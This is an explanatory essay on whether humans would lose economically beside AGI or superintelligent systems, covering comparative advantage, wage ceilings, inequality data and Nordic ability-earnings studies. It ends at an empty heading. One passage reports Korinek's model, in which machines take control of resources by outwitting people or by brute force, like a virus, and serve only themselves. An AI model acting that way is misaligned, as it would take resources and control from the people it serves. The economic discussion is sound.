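# Humans at an economic disadvantage beside superintelligent systems, and whether a civilized society should protect the weaker

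## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

Economists have asked for two centuries what happens to workers when machines can do their jobs. In the extreme case, AI systems, or humans whose abilities technology has raised far above the usual range, could do nearly all work better or more cheaply than ordinary people. People who cannot match them may find no one willing to pay for their work. Buyers with more profitable uses for land and energy may outbid them, and they may have little influence over how society divides what it produces.

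Income, land and influence tend to go together. In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Anton Korinek (2019) noted that ownership confers control, so workers who lose income to AI systems also gradually lose control over resources to the systems' owners. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists Autor and Thompson (2026) wrote that if machines take away the economic value of human expertise, the central difficulty is keeping a democracy stable when the labour market no longer gives most adults significant earning power.

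Discussions of this worry often run together three questions that have separate answers:

- Would people be worse off than they are now, or have less than they need? That is absolute disadvantage.
- Would they be worse off than others, whatever their own level? That is relative disadvantage.
- Does anyone owe them protection?

Absolute disadvantage can occur without relative disadvantage, and vice versa. A drought that ruins every farm in a district leaves each farmer with less than before, but none behind the others. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) described the opposite case, in which families live off their investments while copied minds do the work. These families keep getting richer, but their share of the world's wealth shrinks. He called this "a rich but marginalized lineage".

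Neither kind of disadvantage settles what anyone owes to the people who fall behind. Korinek's way of putting the difficulty was that "the agents that are morally relevant may become increasingly economically irrelevant". A society that looked only at economic value, he observed, would have a reason to phase humanity out once human labour stopped paying for its own upkeep. (He added that he personally advocates keeping humanity alive, in strong terms.)

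### Four sources of a livelihood

A person can make a living by selling work, owning assets, receiving transfers, or producing things for their own use. Most households combine several of these. A nurse sells work, owns small shares in many companies through a pension fund, collects child benefit and perhaps grows some tomatoes. The mix matters because a more capable competitor threatens each source in a different way.

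People can sell their work only if a buyer gains more from it than the wage costs. A competitor who does the same job for less takes that buyer away, without force or ill will. Comparative advantage is the ability to produce a good while giving up less of other goods than someone else would. It may still leave the weaker party something to trade, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum price.

Income from assets does not depend on the owner's talent. A dull heir and a brilliant one collect the same dividend on the same share. But the owner does need other people to keep respecting the title. Someone who starts with debts instead of assets has no dividend to collect.

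A person receives a transfer when someone else chooses to give it or a state taxes someone else to provide it. Examples include a child's upbringing, charity and a state pension. All transfers depend on someone else having income to spare.

Someone who grows their own food or builds their own hut needs no employer or customer, so competition in the labour market cannot directly affect this source, but competition for land can. A tenant farmer loses the field if the landlord accepts a better offer from a data-centre company, however productive the farmer is.

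Of a household's possible sources of support, only the sale of work fails simply because better and cheaper workers have appeared. Income from assets depends on ownership, transfers depend on politics, and self-provision depends on access to land. A collapse in wages therefore does not by itself make a household destitute, but it leaves the household to live entirely on these other sources, which many households have little or none of.

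### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an artificial system far more capable than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. One example would be a single system that outdoes every mathematician, lawyer and general at their own work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a broader definition, which Fitch quotes in an interview with him in *Letter from Utopia*. It covers any intellect, machine or not, that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

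Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can substitute for human workers in all tasks, including physical ones, on the assumption that it has robots to work with. An AGI could keep a plumbing firm's accounts and also fix the pipes. The definition in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* includes any new tasks that the future may create. That addition matters, since new kinds of work are the usual hope for people who lose old ones. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek put the assumption into one line of algebra:

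Y = A · F(K, L + M)

Output Y depends on technology A, ordinary capital K, and the sum of human labour L and machines M. Because L and M are simply added together, a firm can replace people with machines without losing output. An AGI therefore has to be cheap to push wages down, but it need not be brilliant. A superintelligence that can't do manual work, however, might outperform everyone who works at a desk and still leave plumbers in work for some time.

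An enhanced human is a person with abilities that technology has raised well above the ordinary range, for example through a brain implant that lets them learn a profession over a weekend.

Subsistence means the food, shelter and other goods a human needs to stay alive. For a city dweller, that is roughly groceries, a room and some heating in winter. A scarcity economy is one where some needed resource is limited, so one party's use of it leaves less for others. For example, a hectare used for a server farm cannot also be a wheat field. Autor and Thompson hold that AI does not eliminate scarcity, whether people move to new kinds of work or human expertise loses its market value.

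The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more unit of work, and in a competitive market it sets the wage. If a tenth baker brings a bakery an extra £120 a day after the cost of flour, the bakery will not pay that baker more than £120, and competition from other bakeries pushes the wage up to about that amount.

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of productive assets. If a country has an income of 100 and pays 60 in wages, its labour share is 60 percent. If the rest goes to owners, its capital share is 40 percent.

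A falling labour share does not necessarily mean falling wages. Trammell and Korinek found that full automation of production would robustly lower the labour share, but wages might rise or fall, because workers would receive a much smaller share of a much larger output. Suppose the country's income grows from 100, of which workers received 60, to 1,000. At a labour share of 12 percent, workers receive 120, twice what they had, and their loss is only relative. At 3 percent they receive 30, half what they had.

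### How the worry developed

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) traces the idea of machines that substitute directly for workers to David Ricardo in 1821, and lists John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief among the economists who later forecast that machines would replace most human labour. Leontief compared workers with horses, which were still indispensable in 1910 but obsolete by 1960. His warning seemed to be coming true in 1982, when American unemployment was above 10 percent after rising from one business cycle to the next. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, unemployment has generally stayed far below its 1982 high since then, and median real wages have not fallen as Leontief feared. Anyone who revives the comparison has to explain why his forecast would come true now when it did not then.

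In a 1994 essay, Hanson proposed a mechanism that does not require a machine smarter than a person. He supposed that engineers learn to scan a brain and run a model of it on a computer before anyone works out how to program intelligence from scratch. He called such a model an upload. It would work about as well as the person it came from and be easy to copy.

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees to be copied as long as the copy can repay a loan for its own hardware and still earn enough to find life worth living. Most uploads might refuse such a deal, but the few who accepted would keep making copies until the wage for contract lawyers fell close to the lowest that any of them would take. Many of the old contract lawyers would then be out of work, and copies of one mind would make up a large fraction of the profession. Hanson still expected total wealth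 to rise. He advised readers to move from depending on wages to owning assets such as mutual funds and real estate, or, failing that, to save more.

The brain scans are not yet possible, but Hanson noted that the same advice holds if AI comes before uploads. The copying step also applies to any software that can do a job.

In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) put the idea into a standard growth model, which the 2001 paper refined. In the later version, each job makes the others more valuable. Human wages rise with the economy while computers do only a few jobs. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs, starting where the human advantage is smallest. Once they do most jobs, wages can fall about as fast as computer prices, possibly below human subsistence, unless people with capital strongly prefer to be served by humans and will pay extra for it. With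 parameters that Hanson considered conservative, annual growth in world output jumped from 4.3 percent to 45 percent. Human consumption could also rise quickly if humans kept a constant fraction of capital.

In the same paper, Hanson cited his own projection from historical trends that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years, with a median date of around 2025 for the shift. This had not happened by the end of 2026. He had said the projection was very uncertain, and the wage model does not depend on it, so the miss is evidence against his timing more than against the model.

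Bostrom gave the worry its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book's eleventh chapter covers "multipolar" scenarios, in which many AI systems compete and no single one takes over. The passage reproduced in Afflictor's *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?* returns to the horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Bostrom wrote that if demand for human labour fell far enough, wages would drop below subsistence and workers could starve.

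The chapter then points out that people, unlike horses, own capital. Bostrom argued that if they keep it, their total income "would grow astronomically" without any wages, and even people who began with nothing could become rich through charity or a modest tax. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists the conditions for these predictions: cheap substitutes for humans, a rapid introduction, little regulation, and strong protection of property rights. The last condition matters a great deal, because if property rights fail, the capital income may not reach any human. Even if they hold, only people with capital are safe, and everyone else depends on the generosity of others.

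The guide also quotes a dissenter, the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects smart machines always to complement somebody. He forecasts a relative loss but not an absolute one, because the people who work well with machines would grow extremely rich and then employ many of the others, at decent pay, as, in effect, personal servants.

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, modelled humans and machines as two populations on an equal footing, rather than treating machines merely as things people own. Both supply work and use resources to maintain and multiply themselves, with humans using food and machines using electricity. Both also draw on a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. The two populations only compete for resources when machines are not very productive, but more productive machines can help sustain humans.

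The resulting mix of humans and machines depends on who controls the resources. Machines might gain control through the market, by being more productive or more patient than people, or outside it, by outwitting people or using "brute force". Korinek's example of the non-market route is the computer virus, which absorbs resources without paying for them and without being conscious. He concluded that a machine economy that serves only machines is possible.

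Korinek also suggested that this race may have begun. He told the Darden School of Business that firms like Google and Facebook were the most tangible examples of artificial agents, and pointed to the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. This argument is much weaker than the theory, because those firms have human shareholders and their growth has so far enriched people who own assets.

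Later work treats artificial agents as a nearer prospect. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) say that agents that can plan and carry out long tasks with little direct human oversight could be working across the economy within a decade. They leave open what institutions markets with such agents would need.

### What AI systems could do in late 2026

AI systems in late 2026 do a good deal of skilled computer work, but they are not AGI in Epoch AI's sense. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its model of September 2026, scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes per task. The work ranges from updating customer records to analysing scientific data and installing software. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours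 to help researchers with technical problems, because AI agents now handle much of that. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. A human stepped in at least once in over half of the successful jobs on which agents worked for four to eight hours.

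## How wealth and success are distributed today, and how much ability explains

In 2025 the richest tenth of the world's adults received 53 percent of all income, while the poorer half received 8 percent. Wealth, meaning what people own minus what they owe, is even more unequal. These figures come from the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* and its first chapter, *Global Economic Inequality*. The table ranks adults by income in one column and by wealth in the other, so the columns do not describe exactly the same people.

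| Group | Adults | Share of world income | Share of world wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | 2.8 billion | 8% | 2% |
| Middle 40% | 2.2 billion | 39% | 23% |
| Richest 10% | 556 million | 53% | 75% |
| Richest 1% (also counted in the 10%) | 56 million | about 20% | 37% |
| Richest 0.001% (also counted in the 1%) | 56,000 | – | over 6% |

The richest 0.001 percent of people, who would all fit in a football stadium, own three times as much wealth as the poorer half of humanity. They have almost €1 billion each on average, compared with about €6,500 for someone in the poorer half, according to Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025).

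In 1995 the top 0.001 percent held just under 4 percent of world wealth. Since then the poorer half's wealth has grown by 3.4 percent a year, slightly faster than the richest tenth's 2.9 percent but much slower than billionaires' rate of about 8 percent. Over thirty years, a sum growing at 3.4 percent a year multiplies by 2.7, and one growing at 8 percent multiplies by ten. In December 2026 the bank UBS (2026) put billionaires' wealth at a record $19.7 trillion and their number above 3,000 for the first time. Their wealth had risen 25 percent in a year, according to *Billionaire wealth surges to record $19.7 trillion on AI-fueled moonshot bets* (Randall, 2026).

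Spending is distributed more evenly than wealth. The poorest half's share of world consumer spending rose from 7 percent in 2000 to 12 percent in 2025, while the top 1 percent's share fell, according to Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality*. Wealth can become more concentrated even as spending evens out, because very rich people spend only a small part of what they gain and keep the rest as assets. Spending better shows whether people can afford food and rent, while wealth matters more for political influence and for the ability to outbid others for land. The World Inequality Lab found that in France and South Korea, the richest tenth of citizens give most of the money that goes to political campaigns.

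The poorer half of the world's population received about 14 percent of world income in 1820 and receives 8 percent now. But average income per person rose sixteenfold in roughly the same period, so the poorer half's average income rose about ninefold.

### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient compresses a whole distribution into one number between 0 and 1. One way to calculate it is to take the average gap between every pair of people and divide it by twice the average income:

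G = (average gap between two people) / (2 × average income)

Suppose three neighbours earn 10, 20 and 30. The gaps between them are 10, 10 and 20, which average 13.3. Dividing that average by twice the average income, or 40, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.33. If all three earned 20, there would be no gaps and the coefficient would be 0. If one of them earned all 60, the gaps would be 60, 60 and 0, with an average of 40, and the coefficient would be 1.

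The coefficient for disposable income (what households have after taxes and benefits) averages 0.27 in the Nordic countries, compared with 0.36 in the United Kingdom and 0.39 in the United States, according to NBER's *Wage Compression Drives Nordic Income Equality*. The coefficient measures only relative gaps. If the three neighbours' incomes all double, the gap between the richest and the poorest grows from 20 to 40, but the coefficient stays at 0.33.

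### How able are the highest earners?

The average member of the richest 0.001 percent owns roughly 150,000 times as much as the average person in the poorer half. Nobody works 150,000 times as hard or as well as someone else, so fortunes can't be proportional to effort and skill. People might still get rich because of their ability, even if the size of their fortunes depends on something else.

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), the sociologists Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol asked how able the highest earners are, whereas economists normally ask whether able people earn more. They measured ability using the test Sweden used to give nearly all its young men at 18 or 19, when it called them up for military service. The test covered verbal comprehension, technical understanding, spatial ability and logic, and each man received an overall mark from 1 to 9.

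The researchers matched the marks to wages averaged over eleven years around the age of 40. They began with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003. Keeping only Swedish-born men with a test score and a complete eleven-year record left 59,387, according to the sample rules quoted in *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023).

Across the middle of the wage range, better-paid men had clearly higher ability scores. Above about €60,000 a year, scores levelled off at slightly less than one standard deviation above the mean. (On a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the mean outscores about 84 percent of people.) Linköping University (2023) pointed out that men in the top 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2 percent. Hedrih (2023) reported in *More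 intelligent individuals earn more money overall* that scores were also nearly flat among the lowest-paid 30 to 40 percent.

The researchers repeated the analysis with occupational prestige in place of wages and found a similar but weaker plateau. Differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their scores.

The data support the plateau better than the dip at the end of it. A tenth of the sample is almost 6,000 men, but the dip is small and is based on the top 1 percent, only about 590 men.

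In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), the economist Marko Terviö repeated the Swedish study's comparison with Finnish records, using the same age range and a similar conscription test. The strictest version of the sample included 336,000 men. The results for the two countries were almost identical below the top tenth of earners but differed within it. In Finland, the average test score was at the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for men in the top percentile. Average scores therefore rose more over the last ten percentiles of earnings than over the ten before. In the top percentile, 29 percent of Finnish men had the highest possible mark, whereas in Sweden the share with that mark fell steeply above the 97th percentile of earnings.

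Terviö later published the result with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, adding data on more than 350,000 Norwegian men. Their abstract, reproduced in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports very similar patterns in Norway and Finland. Sweden is therefore the exception among three otherwise similar countries, and a poor basis for concluding that ability generally stops mattering at the top.

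The reason Sweden differs is unclear. The Finnish wage records replace every wage in the top 1 percent with that group's median, which would tend to flatten the Finnish curve and so can't explain why it is steeper. Terviö also built a score with weights chosen to predict earnings as well as possible. This might exaggerate the relation, but the army's plain nine-point mark produced a curve of the same shape.

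One of two plausible remaining differences between the Swedish and Finnish data is how hard men tried on the test. Swedes took it before military service, and their records include men who never served, while Finns took it in their first weeks as soldiers. If future high earners in Sweden tended to try less hard, their scores would understate their ability. Terviö offered this only as speculation.

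Studies of wages can miss part of what business owners earn, because owners can often choose to take dividends, which count as capital income, instead of a salary. Terviö found that leaving out business income made little difference in Finland, but Swedish evidence suggests that it could matter there. In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) matched cognitive scores from Swedish conscription tests to tax records for men born between 1951 and 1975. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 22 percent higher earnings and, among men who had any capital income, roughly 80 percent more capital income. Controlling for bequests did not change this, and when the researchers compared brothers, the effect on capital income was still more than twice the effect on earnings.

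Although a share pays the same dividend to any owner, abler people tend to end up with more shares, and with ones that perform better.

The studies disagree about how steeply ability rises with earnings, but they agree fairly well about how able top earners are. In all three countries, the average member of the top 1 percent by earnings outscores roughly four men in five, which is well above average but far from genius. The lowest scores are almost absent among top earners in Finland and Norway.

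### Inheritance, birthplace and luck

Some of the success that ability doesn't explain comes from parents. Van Langenhove (2026), in *Who Reaches the Top?*, followed American families from 2001 to 2021. By their early sixties, 70 percent of the wealthiest tenth of a cohort had received a gift or inheritance, compared with 24 percent of those at the bottom. Among recipients, the transfers were worth 16 percent of lifetime earnings in the top tenth and 7 to 11 percent elsewhere. Folkestad (2025) reported in *The limited role of inheritance in wealth inequality* that in Norway inheritance is a small share of lifetime income for most people and matters mainly for the children of very wealthy parents. According to Ma (2025) in *The $124 trillion Great Wealth Transfer is intensifying*, 91 heirs received a record $297.8 billion in 2025, an average of about $3.3 billion each.

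Even so, inheritance usually lowers the Gini coefficient. If the three neighbours own 10, 20 and 30 and inherit 10, 12 and 14, they end up with 20, 32 and 44. The richest neighbour inherits the most, but the poorest one's wealth doubles, so the Gini coefficient drops from 0.33 to 0.25 even though the gap between richest and poorest widens from 20 to 24.

*Inheritance and wealth inequality*, which uses registers covering the whole Swedish population, found that inheritances cut the Gini coefficient of wealth by 5 to 10 percent but widened absolute gaps. Inheritances also lifted the poorer half of heirs from net debt to positive wealth. The heirs' later behaviour offset part of the equalising effect. In the United States, Van Langenhove found an effect of less than one percent.

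*Wealth and Inheritance in 21st-Century Switzerland* (2026), by Andreas Fuster, Isabel Martínez, Falone Moseka and a co-author, uses 16.7 million tax records from Bern and Lucerne. The largest 1 percent of inheritances made up 31.4 percent of all inherited wealth, according to E4S, the centre that published the study. The richest 1 percent of living people hold a larger share of wealth than that, so here too the Gini coefficient falls when wealth passes to heirs.

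The effect of inheritance on inequality depends on how much people inherit. Morelli, Nolan and colleagues (2025) studied five European countries and the United States, and estimated that inequality would fall if slightly more people inherited, but rise if the additional heirs received large fortunes.

A simple formula in *Dirac's Dilemma of the Economy of Inheritance* (2026) shows how an early lead carries over from one generation to the next:

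W(next generation) = (1 + r) · W(this generation) + Y

Here W is a family's wealth, r is the return on it over a generation, and Y is what the family earns from work. The formula leaves out spending. If two families start with 100 and 10, each earn 50 from work, and make a 50 percent return, the next generation has 200 and 65. The gap grows from 90 to 135, but the richer family goes from being ten times as rich to about three times as rich. If neither family has wages, the next generation has 150 and 15, and the ratio stays at ten in every later generation. In this model, the poorer family catches up in relative terms only because both families earn the same wages.

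Birthplace makes a larger difference to income than any difference in Nordic test scores. The average person in North America and Oceania earns about thirteen times as much as the average person in Sub-Saharan Africa, after the World Inequality Lab's correction for prices. A Swede who scores two standard deviations above the mean earns perhaps one and a half times as much as an average Swede. The conscription studies can't explain the gap between regions, since they compare men who grew up in the same rich country, with the same schools and courts. Yearly education spending per child, for example, is about €9,020 in North America and Oceania and €220 in Sub-Saharan Africa.

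Luck is harder to measure. *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes the mathematical model by Denrell and Liu (2012) that led the Swedish researchers to expect a plateau. In the model, each agent has a fixed level of skill and goes through a series of trials. Early success makes later success more likely, as when a good first job helps someone get the next one. When this effect is strong, the most successful agents are less skilled on average than the moderately successful ones.

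Lucky people can outnumber brilliant ones at the top, mostly because brilliant people are rare. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 are brilliant and half of them reach the top, while each of the other 990 has a one-in-twenty chance of getting there through luck. The top would then include about 50 lucky people and 5 brilliant ones.

Luck may explain the Swedish plateau, but the registers do not measure it. The University of Amsterdam (2023) described luck as "probably" playing a major role, and the evidence supports little more than that. Drive, creativity and social skill might also separate top earners from the rest, and the cognitive test did not measure them. The Finnish army also tested traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation, and those scores, too, rose more and more steeply towards the top of the earnings range.

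There is firmer evidence that high pay can rise without any rise in ability. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found no sign in Swedish data that talent in finance had improved, on average or at the top, as the sector's wages surged. They concluded that its workers were earning growing rents, meaning pay above what was needed to keep them in the job.

### From human ability to machine advantage

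The distribution of wealth among people offers some reassurance about more capable machines, because the cleverest people do not own everything. Heirs keep fortunes they could not have built, because courts enforce their title regardless of their ability. A worker's location and industry can matter more than how good the worker is. Property law and chance limit how far greater ability leads to greater ownership, and they would also limit how much a superintelligence could acquire, for as long as it obeyed the law. Capable workers also keep their own wages, whereas an AI system's earnings go to its owner, so its success would at first show up as some people's wealth.

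But several features of the human case would not carry over, the first being the narrow range of human ability. Marks on the Swedish test spanned about four standard deviations from lowest to highest, and a superintelligence would by definition lie outside that range. A relation that holds within a narrow range can change shape beyond it, and in Finland the curve was getting steeper where the data ended. Some kinds of work already reward extreme ability. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7 percent of men with the highest spatial scores became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of men below the median.

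If brilliant people could be copied, lucky people would no longer outnumber them at the top. In the example above, only 5 brilliant people reach the top, compared with 50 lucky ones, because brilliance is rare. With a hundred copies of each of the 10 brilliant people, about 500 would reach the top alongside the same 50 lucky ones. Hanson's contract lawyer, whose copies take over much of a profession, is an example.

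Chance also matters less to someone who can try many times. A person has one career, and one bad year can ruin it. A company that runs ten thousand copies of a system gets something close to the average result, as long as the copies don't all make the same mistake. Luck could still decide which company gets ahead, since an early lead in customers or data can lead to further gains in the way Denrell and Liu describe.

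A system that runs all week works 168 hours, more than four times as many as a person who works 40, before counting any difference in ability or speed.

If machines became far more capable, today's average worker would be in the position of someone with a very low cognitive score now, so the low end of the human scale may be a closer parallel for ordinary people than the top. In Finland, earnings fell steeply among men with the lowest cognitive scores. Even those men had some protection that people competing with machines would lack, because abler workers are limited in number. Finnish employers have to bid for them, and the jobs they turn down are left for others. An employer who can rent another copy of a capable system for the price of hardware and electricity faces no such shortage.

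## What trade guarantees to the less capable party

An employer who uses a machine for one job can't use it for another at the same time, so people may still have something to sell even if the machine outperforms them at everything. This is the idea behind comparative advantage. In David Ricardo's classic example, England trades cloth for Portugal's wine.

Suppose an AI system can make 100 designs or 50 meals in an hour, while a person can make 1 design or 2 meals.

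| | Output in one hour | Cost of one meal | Cost of one design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 designs or 50 meals | 2 designs | half a meal |
| Person | 1 design or 2 meals | half a design | 2 meals |

The AI is a hundred times as productive as the person at designing and twenty-five times as productive at cooking. But its owner gives up two designs for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a design to cook one, so the person should cook.

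Both sides gain at any price between half a design and two designs per meal. At a price of one design, the person can cook two meals in an hour, eat one and sell the other for a design. Without trade, the same hour would have produced one meal and half a design. The AI's owner gets a meal for one design instead of giving up two designs to have the AI cook it. Both sides can gain however far ahead the AI is, provided its lead is bigger in one job than in the other. If the AI were a hundred times as productive as the person at both jobs, each side would give up half a design to make a meal, and neither would gain by trading.

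The person therefore still has something to sell, but perhaps not at a good price. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that comparative advantage is compatible with mass displacement and collapsing wages.

Ricardo later came to worry about machines. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) quote a private letter from 1821 in which he wrote that if machinery could do everything workers did, there would be "no demand for labor". This worry is easier to reconcile with his theory of trade when the number of machines can grow. A firm that wants more meals can buy another machine instead of hiring a worker, whereas England could not create a second Portugal to trade with.

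### The ceiling on the wage

The AI needs 2/50 of an hour, or 4 percent, to cook the two meals that take a person a full hour. A buyer who can rent the AI will therefore pay the person at most 4 percent of what a machine-hour costs:

highest hourly wage = cost of a machine-hour × (person's hourly output ÷ machine's hourly output)

The person's hourly pay can be at most $4 if a machine-hour costs $100, or 4 cents if it costs $1. Designing would pay even less, since the person produces only 1 percent as much design work as the AI.

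The economist Pascual Restrepo derives the same limit for a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). In his model, AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. Wages end up no higher than the value of the computing power needed to replicate what a person does. Some jobs may stay entirely human, but they pay less than this limit because so many people compete for them that computing power earns more elsewhere.

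Restrepo also points out that when one side is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, contrary to the common picture of trade in which each side specialises completely. The price then depends on how much of one good the larger side gives up to make the other. In the cooking example, a meal would sell for two designs, because the AI's owner gives up two designs to make one. The person would earn four designs for an hour of cooking, instead of the one they could make by designing. The smaller party gets the whole gain from trade, and the wage is at the ceiling.

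A wage of 4 cents an hour also buys more than it seems to. If machine time were the only cost of a meal, a fall in the price of a machine-hour from $100 to $1 would cut the price of a meal from $2 to 2 cents. The person's hourly wage would fall from $4 to 4 cents but still buy two meals. The danger comes from expenses, such as rent, that do not fall with the price of machine time.

### What it takes to produce alone

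Under the theorem, a person who trades does at least as well as they would producing alone. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, gives the example that workers in Italy are paid more because they can trade with the rest of the world.

But producing alone requires land and tools. The cook in the example needs ingredients, a kitchen and a building to put it in. If someone else outbids the cook for the building, the cook can no longer make two meals an hour for their own use, which is the option the theorem compares with trade.

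The same gap appears in Restrepo's argument that AGI cannot lower workers' total wages. He reasons that some workers could always withdraw into a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. Competitive markets would therefore have to pay workers at least that much in total, though workers with particular skills could still earn less. He acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

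He still expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that people also own land, so their combined income from land and labour would rise even if wages fell. But this argument is about humanity's total income, and tenants who own no land would have only their wages.

### How expensive machine time will be

Because the ceiling depends on the cost of machine time, much of the argument about future wages is about that cost. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argued that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at every task, because a shortage of computing power would limit AI but not people. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* similarly describes humans as limited by time and AI as limited by computing power.

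In Smith's example, an AI doctor provides $1,000 of value in a medical appointment and a human doctor provides $200. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so the human sees the patient. Smith suggested that people in a very rich society might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Readers objected that computing power would become very cheap. Smith replied that no amount of computing power would defeat the argument, because more AI makes society richer and so raises the value of AI's best uses. His reply is a good reason to think that machine time will never be free, but a weaker reason to think it will stay expensive, since a price can fall for decades without reaching zero.

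Critics think human wages will fall because owners can keep adding machines. As long as an extra machine earns more than it costs to build and run, someone has a reason to build it, and each addition pushes the rent machines earn down towards that cost. In a model for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett treats billions of AI workers as an increase in the supply of labour. If capital such as factories and equipment does not grow as fast, each additional worker adds less to output.

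The history of computing mostly supports the critics. In a 2026 discussion with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited a finding by the economist Chad Jones that computing's share of the economy has been falling, even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. Trammell said that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, can be read pessimistically to mean that the value of a computation halves every 18 months.

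Recent experience favours Smith's view. Patel said that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, although the world had far more computing power. Demand can evidently grow faster than supply for some years.

Restrepo's estimates suggest why both sides may be right at different times. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers, on a 2023 estimate, at about 10^21, which would equal only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But he also cites an eventual limit of 10^54, at which all human brainpower combined would be negligible. Smith answers that chip factories keep getting harder to build, since their cost doubles every four years according to Rock's law. But people have designed and built the factories so far, so that trend may not hold once machines can do so.

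High rents alone would not protect wages. If the AI learned to cook 500 meals an hour and still cost $100, the wage ceiling would fall from $4 to 40 cents.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, raises the further problem that a machine's work may be better as well as faster. To illustrate with Smith's own numbers, suppose the price of the computing power for an appointment falls to $700. A patient who pays that for an appointment worth $1,000 gains $300. The human doctor's appointment is worth only $200, so the patient would gain less from it even if it were free. Five visits to a mediocre doctor do not add up to one visit to an excellent one, so the human doctor would have no patients at any positive price.

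According to the same reply, most jobs use up valuable materials, and explaining a task to a person takes time. These costs matter more as the wage ceiling falls. At a ceiling of 2 cents per meal, a cook who wastes 3 cents more in ingredients per meal than the machine does is a net loss to an employer, even unpaid. Patel similarly argued that if AI systems work thousands of times faster than people and firms organise production around them, a single human step could slow everything down.

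When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain. He wrote that they depend on some limit that applies to AI but not to humans, and he now favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need. He also accepts that wages could drop suddenly when machines take over the last task that only people could do, as in a model by Korinek and Suh. A lasting shortage of machine time could support wages, but in this version of his argument, laws may have to create that shortage.

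### Whether AGI would make labour worthless

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that AGI would not make human labour worthless. Barnett replied that human labour might still be worth less than a person needs to live on. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) gave three reasons to expect a better outcome.

AI and people are not perfect substitutes. Perfect substitutes would trade at the same rate in every job, so an AI that could replace ten programmers would also have to replace exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without a college degree are far from perfect substitutes. Their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can swap one group for the other, is just under 2, while for perfect substitutes it is infinite. When substitutes are imperfect, more AI lets each person produce more, because people free AI for the jobs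 where its lead is largest. Tabarrok concedes that wages could still fall if the goods people make get cheaper faster than people's output rises.

This reason does not remove the wage ceiling. The AI in the cooking example is already an imperfect substitute, since it is 100 times as productive as the person in one job and 25 times as productive in the other, yet the person still earns at most 4 percent of the cost of a machine-hour for each hour of work. Restrepo's model also lets the machine's lead vary from job to job. To earn a living wage, a person needs at least one job in which replacing them with a machine would cost more than that wage.

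Tabarrok's second reason is that people can use new technology and capital. Farmers still make a living after a steep fall in food prices because a tractor lets each of them grow much more. He had earlier credited comparative advantage for the rise in wages over the past few centuries, even though the labour supply grew enormously. He now thinks the main causes were technology and capital, which grew faster than the labour supply.

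But better technology also improves the machines that compete with people. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sketches a model in which firms can invest either in tools for workers or in full automation. With conventional parameter values, wages stay level only if workers' tools improve at least a third as fast as automation does. If automation improves by 10 percent a year, tools would have to improve by about 3.3 percent. If they improve by only 1 or 2 percent, wages eventually fall below subsistence. The model is very simple, but it shows that wages can fall even when workers' tools improve every year.

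The third reason is that people own the AI systems and will spend the income on things other people make. Tabarrok says this could fail if people spent most of their money on AI-made status goods in virtual worlds. He also worries about fairly expensive robots with roughly human intelligence, which could replace many workers without making society much richer.

### The comparison with horses

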